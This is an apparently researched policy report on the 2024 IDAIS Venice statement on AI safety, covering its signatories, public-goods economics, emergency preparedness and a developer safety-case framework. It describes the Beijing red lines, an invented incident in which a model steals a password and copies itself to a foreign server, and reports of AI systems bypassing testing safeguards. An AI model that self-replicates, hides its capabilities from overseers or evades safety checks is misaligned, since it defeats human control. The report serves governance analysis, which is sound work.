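# The 2024 Venice statement on AI safety as a global public good

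## The Venice meeting, its signatories and its central claim

In September 2024, Chinese and Western computer scientists, scholars of law and politics, and a few former office-holders agreed in Venice on a short text about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argued that the risks from such systems are global and that states should therefore work on safety together. It called for agreements and institutions for emergencies, a framework under which developers must show that their most capable models are safe, and independent research across the world on safety and on ways of checking safety claims. The statement is not binding, but it drew attention because Chinese and American scientists signed the same text while their countries were competing for the lead in AI.

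Diplomats call a meeting like this a Track II dialogue, in which people who do not speak for their governments discuss a matter between states and hope that officials will take up the results. The model comes from the Cold War. In *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'* (*The New York Times*), Meaghan Tobin (2024) reported that Yoshua Bengio, one of the Venice conveners, pointed to the talks between American and Soviet scientists that helped to avert nuclear catastrophe. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, cites the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and helped to prepare several arms-control treaties. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, used research on Track II diplomacy to advise organisers of such meetings on AI. Fynn Heide then co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series that includes the Venice meeting.

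That series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI, an American non-profit research group, organised the first meeting with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. Gardels wrongly places that meeting at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit in the same week. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines, things that an AI system must never do or make possible, and published them in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. The third meeting was in Venice. The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems.

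The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), and dealt with cyber and biological attacks that AI makes easier. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) highlights the declaration's forecast that within a year, non-state groups with minimal technical capacity would have some cyberattack capabilities that only states had before. The signatories asked states to recognise a "common threat" but did not use the phrase "global public good" in the declaration.

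### The meeting

Four scientists convened the Venice dialogue. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, at Berggruen's Casa dei Tre Oci. The Forum was then a project of FAR.AI and has since become an independent non-profit, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

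Tobin and FAR.AI's list of past events, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, date the meeting to 5–8 September 2024, while FAR.AI's report of the meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, gives 6–8 September. The organisers describe a three-day event, so the participants probably gathered on the 5th and worked from the 6th.

According to Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), the first day's sessions covered early-warning thresholds (levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line), AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced models), verification (checking a safety claim without having to trust whoever makes it) and international governance. The statement came out of these discussions. Policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined on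 the second day, and the scientists presented the text to them. No one had negotiated it on behalf of a state. The group released it on 16 September.

In FAR.AI's report, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a reference in making policies and regulations. This is weak evidence of influence, because he named no policy and, as a convener, had an interest in the statements seeming influential.

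### Who signed

The fullest list of signatories has 33 names. A shorter list has 31, omitting Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, even though he was a convener. The table sorts the 33 by their main role at the time, though several people would fit in two rows.

| Role | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists at universities and research institutes | 14 | Yoshua Bengio, Chen Xin, He Tianxing, Geoffrey Hinton, Lu Chaochao, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Chao, Yang Yaodong, Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang, Ya-Qin Zhang |
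| Governance, policy and standards | 6 | Dan Baer, Gillian Hadfield, Sebastian Hallensleben, Benjamin Prud'homme, Robert Trager, Xue Lan |
| Former holders of public office | 3 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Fu Ying, Mary Robinson |
| Staff of AI companies | 2 | Sam Bowman (Anthropic), Tang Jie (Zhipu AI) |
| Government bodies | 2 | Kwok-Yan Lam, Ong Chen Hui (both Singapore) |
| Hosts and organisers | 6 | Isabella Duan, Adam Gleave, Fynn Heide, Conor McGurk, Dawn Nakagawa, Saad Siddiqui |

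Twelve of the 33 signatories came from China's universities, laboratories and public life. At least seven worked at American universities, companies and institutes, not counting the Safe AI Forum's own staff. The rest were mostly from Canada, Singapore and Europe. The Chinese signatories carry more political weight than their academic titles suggest. Fu Ying was a senior diplomat, and Tobin notes that some of the research institutions involved receive state funds and advise the government. Six of the 33 signatories had hosted or organised the event.

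No head of a leading Western AI laboratory signed. Bowman was a researcher at Anthropic, and nobody signed for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Chinese companies were also less well represented than in the Beijing red lines six months earlier, which the chief executives of Zhipu AI and RealAI and the head of research at ByteDance had signed. None of the three signed in Venice. No serving American or Chinese government official signed either, which is normal for Track II. Ong, of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, was the only signatory from a government ministry or agency, and Lam ran Singapore's AI safety institute. The statement therefore shows that prominent scientists on both sides could agree on a text, but the companies and the two governments that would have to carry it out had not agreed to it.

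A signature is also no proof of presence in Venice. Hinton, the third Turing Award winner on the list, took part remotely.

### The argument

The signatories argued that AI systems are approaching human intelligence and will probably surpass it in the coming decades, perhaps very soon. They warned that losing control of such systems, or using them maliciously, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that nobody yet has the science to control and safeguard them. They described these risks as global by nature. Their central claim was that it is therefore necessary to "recognize AI safety as a global public good" and to work towards global governance.

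The premise about timing has held up well. By April 2026, the London signatories were describing systems that complete coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks. The premise about missing science is a reason to fund research, regardless of who funds it. The last step of the argument is the weakest. Even if a danger crosses every border, protection from it may not be a public good in the economist's sense, and a public good does not always need global governance. The Venice text does not define the term, so readers have to work out for themselves how the economics applies.

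The idea was older than the meeting. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to hold AI training data, had already called the safety of AI systems a public good. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argued that safety, as a public good, "may be underfunded by default" and proposed an international research project in response. At Ditchley Park, IDAIS (2023) had used the full phrase "global public good" and asked for public and private money, with advances in safety "shared widely". The Venice statement went further by putting the phrase in its title and basing three proposals on it.

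### Public goods, with numbers

A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable if nobody can keep others from enjoying it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) illustrates the four combinations with international examples. An oil reserve is a private good, both rival and excludable. A satellite network is a club good, non-rival but excludable. Ocean fish are a common good, rival but non-excludable. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are public goods, neither rival nor excludable. Trager, one of the Venice signatories, is among the paper's sixteen authors, though the paper does not promote the statement.

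Public goods tend to be underfunded, as a hypothetical example with ten states shows. One unit of safety effort costs the state that pays for it 3 and gives each of the ten states, including the payer, a benefit of 1. The payer loses 2, while the world as a whole gains 10 in benefits for a cost of 3. No state acting in its own interest will therefore pay for the effort, even though it would leave the world better off by 7.

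Promises alone do not remove the difficulty. If all ten states pay for one unit each, every state receives 10, spends 3 and comes out 7 ahead. A state that quietly drops out spends nothing and still receives 9 from the others. Whatever the others do, a state is better off by 2 if it doesn't pay. In general, if each unit benefits each of *n* states by *b* and costs the payer *c*, the problem arises whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*. Economists call this free-riding. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same pattern among AI developers and states, each of which gains from the others' spending on safety and would prefer that the others bear the cost.

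In the same example, not every state needs to sign. If only four states contribute, each puts in 3 and receives 4, while the other six receive 4 without contributing. The four are better off than if nobody contributed, provided they can hold one another to the agreement. A single state that valued the unit at more than 3 would contribute even if no other state did. Blomquist and colleagues take this last possibility from the economist Mancur Olson, who called a group "privileged" when some member has enough reason to supply the good by itself. A great power might fund AI safety to protect its own people, and other countries would benefit too. So even if AI safety is a public good, it doesn't follow that it needs global governance. But Blomquist and colleagues caution that great powers acting alone may also drive one another into a faster race.

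In the example so far, each state's effort adds to the total, but much of AI safety works differently. If one laboratory loses control of a dangerous system, care taken elsewhere may do little to protect anyone. Economists call this a weakest-link good, because the lowest effort determines how well everyone is protected, as with a sea wall shared by ten villages. In a weakest-link version of the example, each of the ten states can pay 3 for proper safeguards, and each receives 5 if all ten pay and nothing otherwise. Every state gains 2 if all pay, but if one does not, the other nine each lose 3 and get no protection.

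Here the careless state gains nothing from the others' efforts and would be 2 better off if it joined them. But a state will spend its 3 only if it trusts the other nine to spend theirs, so verification is far more valuable than in the first example. Rich states also have a reason to pay for safeguards in a poor one.

Rivalry makes this worse, because the careless state may also gain a lead. If that lead is worth more than 2 to it, mutual trust is no longer enough, and the others have to reward safeguards or penalise their absence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who was not part of the dialogue, told Tobin that Washington and Beijing each worry that if they "pump the brakes" the other will "zoom ahead". *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that a state may sign an agreement and carry on in secret, or may drop its safeguards when the government changes. After its own change of government,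 the United States dropped President Biden's 2023 order that companies report safety details of powerful models.

The better of the two pictures depends on the danger. Research findings mostly add up, and a single good one can benefit everyone. Containing a runaway system is closer to a weakest-link problem, although the only links are states where someone can build or run such a system. There are few such states today, but openly released models increase the number because developers cannot recall them.

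### Where the claim holds

As an outcome, AI safety passes both tests. If no system escapes human control, a farmer in Chad benefits as much as an engineer in California, and no one could exclude either of them. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that the computing power, research money and skilled people that produce this outcome are rival and excludable, and that states may want to keep even safety tools to themselves to gain an advantage. With this distinction, the Venice claim holds for the outcome, but states pay for tests, staff and machines, and who gains from sharing has to be considered separately for each.

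Some safety work mainly benefits the organization that does it. A bank that stops its AI assistant from leaking customers' records is protecting its own business and would do so without a treaty. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* concedes that how far developers free-ride on safety depends on how safety affects what consumers do. The market supplies a fair amount of safety where customers can see that a product is safe and will pay for it. The argument for public money is strongest for reducing the risk of a worldwide catastrophe, because customers can hardly see a slightly lower risk, let alone pay for it.

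Other safety work makes the systems more powerful. A technique that gets a model to follow its operators' intentions more reliably makes the model both safer and more useful, to armies as well as hospitals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists what a state might fear from sharing such work: speeding up dangerous capabilities everywhere, helping a particular rival, disclosing sensitive information, and giving ill-intentioned participants an opening to do harm. In the ten-state example, a state that counts its chief rival's gain of 1 as its own loss of 1 loses 3 by paying, instead of 2. The Venice signatories called on states to treat safety as an area of cooperation apart from their rivalry, which is hard mainly because some safety work also makes the systems more powerful.

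The more defensible claim is therefore narrower than the one in the statement's title. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a later exchange among scientists, makes roughly this narrower claim. It says that "certain" safety advances give little competitive edge and serve a common interest, much as Boeing and Airbus share aviation safety information while competing for orders.

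The term "public good" also raises an objection of principle, because it suggests that everyone should contribute, while a handful of companies and states create most of the danger from advanced AI. Clean air is a public good too, but governments still make factory owners pay for filters. Blomquist and colleagues share this concern and insist that broad cooperation must not dilute the accountability of leading developers. They also warn against safety rules that hold back poorer countries' use of AI. The Venice statement partly answers the first concern because its safety framework puts the burden of proof on developers, though its title doesn't reflect this.

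### AI safety and AI itself

People often misquote the central claim. In the *Fortune* article *AI could soon be beyond our control*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) wrote that governments should think of AI as a global public good. Gardels writes of "regulating AI as a global public good", although the article's headline uses the correct phrase. The signatories wrote "AI safety", and leaving out "safety" changes the policy. If AI itself is the public good, a country that withholds chips or models is depriving others of it, but if the public good is safety, withholding a model that could help to build a weapon may be a way of providing it.

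AI is plainly excludable in the economist's sense, since companies charge for it and governments restrict its export. Calling the technology a public good therefore expresses how the speaker would like the world to treat it. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 says AI can be an international public good for humanity. This claim about AI is easily confused in Chinese with the Venice statement's claim about AI safety, because the plan and the Chinese version of the statement both use the noun *gonggong chanpin*, literally "public product".

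Bengio has described both AI safety and AI itself as global public goods. In the same month as the Venice meeting, he co-sponsored the Manhattan Declaration, a ten-point text on AI research. According to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good*, the declaration was meant to foster AI itself as a global public good, but Blomquist and colleagues take the public good in it to be scientific knowledge about AI. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, argues that societies will flourish alongside the most powerful AI only if they recognise its risks as global and manage the technology as a global public good. In slides from the same year, he argues that market forces and national competition alone cannot manage such systems. This is a demand about who should control the technology, and it goes well beyond what the Venice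 signatories signed.

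## Emergency preparedness agreements and the national AI safety institutes

The Venice signatories asked states for something short of joint control of AI, starting with emergency preparedness. Because they thought catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time", they wanted states to prepare now, regardless of how soon each expects advanced systems. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the Venice sessions focused on how to enforce the red lines from Beijing.

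### From national authorities to an international body

Under the plan in the IDAIS statement, each state would set up an AI safety authority, a domestic body able to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks. An international body would then bring these authorities together, and they would commit to a minimum set of measures.

The signatories listed these measures without defining them, so the definitions here follow the terms' usual meanings. Registration puts a model on an official record. It comes first because an authority can hardly monitor a model it doesn't know exists. Disclosure gives the authority facts about the model, such as test results, and incident reporting covers problems that occur afterwards. A tripwire is a condition agreed in advance that triggers a set response, and a contingency plan sets out who does what in a severe case.

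Over time the international body would also set standards and help enforce them. The signatories' example of a penalty is making market access depend on compliance. Suppose a state gains 5 by skipping safeguards and earns 20 from selling AI services abroad. If other states cut off more than a quarter of that trade, the state loses more than it gains by skipping safeguards. The threat works best against small exporters. It is much weaker against the United States and China, whose companies supply the models that everyone else wants to buy, so a boycott would also hurt the states imposing it.

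In the long run, the signatories wanted an international regime that prevents anyone from developing models that could pose a global catastrophic risk. Such a regime would go far beyond a forum where national officials exchange information, and the statement includes no timetable or voting rule for moving from one to the other.

### An invented incident

Suppose a company in Country A has registered a new model with Country A's authority and disclosed its test results. During an internal trial, the model obtains a password and copies itself to a server in Country B. Copying itself without human approval would cross one of the Beijing red lines, and the states have made it a tripwire. The company notices within an hour, stops the trial and alerts A's authority.

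The plan works up to this point only if someone has decided beforehand what counts as copying, including whether a copy on the company's own test machine counts. Under the statement, the international body ensures that states adopt tripwires, while experts and safety authorities draw up the arrangements for reporting and contingencies. No one is explicitly responsible for deciding where a tripwire lies.

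False alarms make that decision harder. If 200 registered models each set off a false alarm once in a hundred years on average, and one real escape occurred among them all every twenty years, the result would be two false alarms a year, or forty for every real escape. If every alarm shut down a data centre, companies would soon press for a less sensitive tripwire, or ignore it. A workable plan would therefore begin with responses that are easy to make every time, such as a telephone call, and demand more evidence for more disruptive ones, but the statement does not grade its responses in this way.

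Next, A's authority has to notify B's, but it has reasons to wait, since a report may expose a security hole or a trade secret and will embarrass the company. The signatories set no deadline for notification and did not define "severe incident."

Someone then has to switch off the server. Country A's authority can give orders to its own company but not to anyone in country B. B's authority can act only if B's law allows it, and the server may belong to a hospital. The statement gives the international body no power to order a shutdown in any country. Market penalties might have pushed B to pass the necessary law a year earlier, but they take months to have an effect, and a copy can spread in hours. A good contingency plan would name an official in each country who has the power to act, and the countries would rehearse it. This may be the most useful part of the proposal, but it is also the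 least developed.

Now suppose the model belongs to A's armed forces. A has probably not registered it, and B sees only an intruder of unknown origin. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that others could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. The signatories neither included nor exempted secret and military projects. States are unlikely to register such systems with one another, but they could still report incidents. A could tell B that the intrusion is a malfunction, not an attack, without describing the system.

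### The institutes and their changing names

When the Venice statement was issued in September 2024, the AI safety institutes were the closest thing to AI safety authorities. The signatories credited the institutes' creation to two intergovernmental summits, Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in May 2024, and asked states to fund the institutes properly. In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union had already signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

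China was not a member. Singapore, home of the two Venice signatories from government bodies, was.

The British and American AI safety institutes began by testing models under voluntary agreements with developers. They could warn about dangers they found but could not order a company to withdraw a model. To become the kind of authorities the signatories of the Venice statement meant, they would have needed legal powers and staff for emergencies.

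In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It shifted the institute's focus away from bias and free speech and towards crime and national security threats, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. The center was also told to assess rival countries' AI systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That last task is hard to reconcile with an international body that makes market access depend on common standards.

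In December 2025 the network also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name appears in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which leaders and companies signed in November 2026. The word "safety" is now gone from all three names, though much of the testing has continued. Common measurements are useful in an emergency because two authorities that test in the same way can agree more quickly on whether a model is dangerous, but they don't give anyone the power to respond.

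In February 2025, several Chinese institutions presented China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at an event around the Paris AI summit. In Chinese it is called a research network, which is a better description because it links existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Three of the Venice signatories, Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, played prominent roles.

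CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a Chinese partner to talk to, but it cannot license a model or order a shutdown. Those powers lie with the state's regulators, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China. Since 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services that could sway public opinion with the agency. China therefore already has a kind of model registration, although one of its main purposes is to control content. Most of the people who discuss catastrophic risk with foreigners are not involved in running the register.

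### What other governments signed in 2026

Two texts from the autumn of 2026 come closest to the Venice proposal. On 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carried the names of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. It cited AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November.

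| Venice proposal | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| National authorities that detect and respond to incidents | No such request | Oversight by national authorities, without new emergency powers |
| An international body for the authorities | Explore a new international institution | Strengthen existing networks and explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
| Model registration | None | None |
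| Disclosure | Transparent safety protocols from companies | Developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks |
| Incident reporting | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | Work towards a common classification and timely sharing, including warning signs |
| Tripwires | An institution able to convene states when models cross capability thresholds | No common tripwires, but developers commit to shutdown mechanisms |
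| Contingency plans | None | Rapid alerts and collective responses, without a plan |
| Penalties, such as loss of market access | None | None, though incentives are possible |

Incident reporting is the only item on which all three texts clearly agree. It is also among the least demanding, since a state can report an accident without giving up any control over its companies. Both later texts omit registration, so an authority would depend on companies to come forward.

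The Call for Control went furthest on institutions. It proposed a body that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach capability thresholds, but it asked United Nations members only to "explore" creating it. In Paris, governments and companies made more practical commitments. They promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers also committed to mechanisms that can shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. In the invented incident, these mechanisms would stop the trial in Country A but not the copy in Country B.

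The United States, China, India and Russia are on neither list of signatories. The governments of the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, were also missing in Venice. Britain, France and Japan signed in Paris but were not among the first supporters of the Call for Control, which remained open to other leaders. The Dutch ministry lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. The presence of OpenAI and Anthropic is a real change, because no company had committed itself to the Venice text.

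### Washington and Beijing

Officials from the two missing governments instead discussed AI risks with each other in May 2024, and later that year the two sides agreed that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risks then stopped for two years. During President Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026, the governments agreed to set up a new dialogue. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the dialogue to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and thought talks could start within four to eight weeks.

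Four months later, on 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The proposal did not include chip export controls. China's commerce ministry later described an exchange at that round of trade talks as the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The dialogue has therefore been held at least once, but under officials responsible for trade and finance.

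A few days later, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments formally agreed to a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The next round was due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other, questions the Venice signatories had also left open.

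It is uncertain whether the November round took place. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described a dialogue planned for that city, at which the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. After Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date for the next dialogue. By early December there was no public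 report of a separate session, though officials may have held one around the summit.

The military understanding covers an area that the Venice signatories did not address. It would not have helped in the hypothetical incident, however, because human approval of every strike does not stop an unregistered military model from escaping from a laboratory.

### Did the statement have any influence?

There is little direct evidence that the scientists influenced the Paris commitments or the incident channel, though both resemble the Venice proposal. The main evidence is Ya-Qin Zhang's remark that governments had drawn on IDAIS statements. He made it in September 2024, when the organisers announced the Venice statement. No government had yet had time to write policy from that text, so he can only have meant the earlier statements from Ditchley Park and Beijing.

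The dates also rule out China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control, as an example. China's standards committee for cybersecurity published it on 9 September 2024, one day after the Venice meeting ended and a week before the group released its text.

A closer match to the Venice proposal came in April 2025, when Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China should build systems for monitoring AI technology, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies. But Chinese officials have long used the same vocabulary for floods and epidemics, so they could easily have applied it to AI without the Venice meeting.

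The leaders' texts of 2026 do not mention IDAIS. The Paris signatories named their forerunners, including the Seoul commitments by AI companies, a G7 meeting in Evian, a United Nations Security Council meeting and the Call for Control. The omission is only weak evidence against the scientists' influence, because governments usually cite other governments rather than unofficial dialogues.

Any influence on governments more plausibly came through people than through documents. Fu Ying, who signed in Venice and took part in CnAISDA, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign policy think tank, cited the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, to argue that managing AI's risks had become a global issue. Bengio and Fu may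 well have shaped official thinking, but they had several platforms, and the effect of one statement is hard to separate from the rest of their work. Showing that the statement itself mattered would require a draft, a memo or an official who remembers taking a clause from it. The evidence suggests at most that the Venice meeting helped spread ideas that governments were also hearing from elsewhere.

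### For and against a global body

The best argument for an international body is that authorities like those in Countries A and B, which have never agreed on what an incident is or whom to call, will lose hours in an emergency, when they have few to spare. If one careless country can endanger all the others, cooperation among the careful ones is not enough. A permanent body would also give smaller countries access to expertise and trusted tests, which the leaders behind the Call for Control explicitly wanted. And it might survive a change of government better than an understanding between two presidents.

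A body with nearly two hundred members, however, would be slow, and its members would hesitate to report weaknesses in their own systems. A direct line between Washington and Beijing is faster and covers the two countries that produce most of the leading models. Each side also has a selfish reason to want one. Former US officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say little in them.

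A further objection to enforcement is that whoever writes the standards gains power over everyone else's industry. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, one of the Chinese experts who commented on the May agreement, supports incident reporting and early warning between China and the United States. But she says China would not accept a place in risk-assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone, and she also rejects a closed club of a few technological powers. A bilateral channel avoids frameworks defined by the United States alone, but it still excludes other countries.

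The US government rejects the global version outright. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said that its bad elements needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". A president who opposed only globalist regulation could still accept strict rules at home, but either wording covers the Venice proposal for an international body that sets and enforces standards.

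Xi has taken nearly the opposite position. In Shanghai in July 2026, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards. In Shenzhen, he called for coordination with the United States to keep AI under human control. But China signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration.

These positions are compatible with the first half of the Venice proposal. States can agree on what to report, whom to call and how to rehearse a response without accepting a common regulator, and the United States and China have begun to do so. The second half, in which a body enforces standards by restricting trade, has no prospect while the United States opposes it. An incident channel also does not stop developers from releasing models that they should not release. The commentator Gilad Abiri therefore proposes in Caixin that the two governments next address what developers must do before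 release.

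## The safety assurance framework for developers

The second Venice proposal would require developers to show that their most capable models are safe before releasing them. It would therefore act earlier than an incident channel, which is useful only once something has gone wrong. The red lines that IDAIS published in Beijing six months earlier define what such a model must not do.

### The Beijing red lines

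There are five red lines. The first is that an AI system may copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, only if people expressly agree to it and take part. The next three are that no system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence, substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The fifth is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or ability to cross the other four. Enforcing those four depends on the fifth, because tests reveal little about a model that can hide its capabilities.

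Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are imprecise. A search engine already helps a would-be weapon designer a little, and the signatories did not define how much more help is too much. In Venice, they acknowledged that scientists still had to agree on the risks and where to draw the lines.

The Beijing text already put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with rigorous tests, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". The Venice signatories no longer accepted tests alone for the most capable models.

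### A model's path through the framework

The signatories did not set numbers for the early-warning thresholds or decide who should, so the numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests a model on fifty simulated break-ins to computer networks to see how close it is to the red line on cyberattacks. The early-warning threshold is twenty successful break-ins. The model succeeds at twelve, so it needs only limited testing. Its successor succeeds at thirty-one. The successor may not have crossed the red line, but it may be close, so the developer must now give the national authority a high-confidence safety case.

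A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes it as a hierarchy in which smaller claims support larger ones. For example, the top claim might be that the model, as sold, will not carry out a damaging cyberattack on its own. It would rest on the claims that the model refuses such tasks, that a separate filter catches those it fails to refuse, and that staff can shut it down within minutes. The evidence would be test results, the filter's record and shutdown drills. For very advanced systems, the Venice signatories also wanted the case to cover the company, including its incentives. An examiner might ask whether the manager who approves a release earns a bonus for meeting the launch date.

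According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers in other industries prepare a safety case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and the board or a regulator then decides. The Venice framework follows roughly this order, but some of its steps are more binding than others.

| Step | When it applies | Wording in the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Regular tests for dangerous capabilities | Throughout | States "should mandate" them |
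| Independent audit, with access to staff, systems and records | Before release | States "should mandate" it |
| High-confidence safety case | Above an early-warning threshold | Developers "should submit" it |
| Approval of the safety case by independent experts | Above a threshold, before further training or release | States "could require" it |
| Monitoring | After release | "Critical", but states choose the methods |
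| Professional duty of engineers to protect the public | Throughout | States "can help" to establish it |

Expert approval is the only step at which an outsider could clearly stop a model, and it is optional. IDAIS says that developers "must demonstrate" to the authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. If that means developers must convince the authorities, approval is already required. Otherwise, a state could follow every recommendation in the statement and still let a company release a model whose safety case had not convinced the authorities.

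The proposal is also unclear about when a safety case is due. The short version calls for one before a model is deployed, while the longer version also covers systems under development. The difference matters because a model can copy itself during an internal trial, long before it is deployed.

For models already released, the signatories suggested continuous automated assessment of the model's behaviour, central databases of incidents, and reports on where critical systems use AI. They also wanted run-time checks of whether the assumptions of the safety case still hold. For example, if the safety case relies on the model never controlling industrial equipment, and a customer connects it to the pumps of a waterworks, the check should detect this and shut the model down safely, which may mean handing the pumps to a human operator first.

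### Why clean tests prove little

The signatories thought that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. For example, suppose a model fails dangerously with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*np*). That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a dangerous failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

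About 3,000 trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, and a limit of 1 in a million takes about 3 million such trials. If customers then use the model ten million times a day, even a rate of 1 in a million means ten failures a day. How serious that is depends on the harm each failure does, which is far greater for a cyberattack than for a rude answer.

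Aviation has faced the same problem. An airliner's critical systems may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Regulators still certify airliners because engineers understand the design well enough to argue that it contains few or no faults. That knowledge also lets engineers conclude more from each test. If they are 95% confident that a system has no faults, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* likely. Without such knowledge, the chance of even another *n* hours without a failure is only about 50%.

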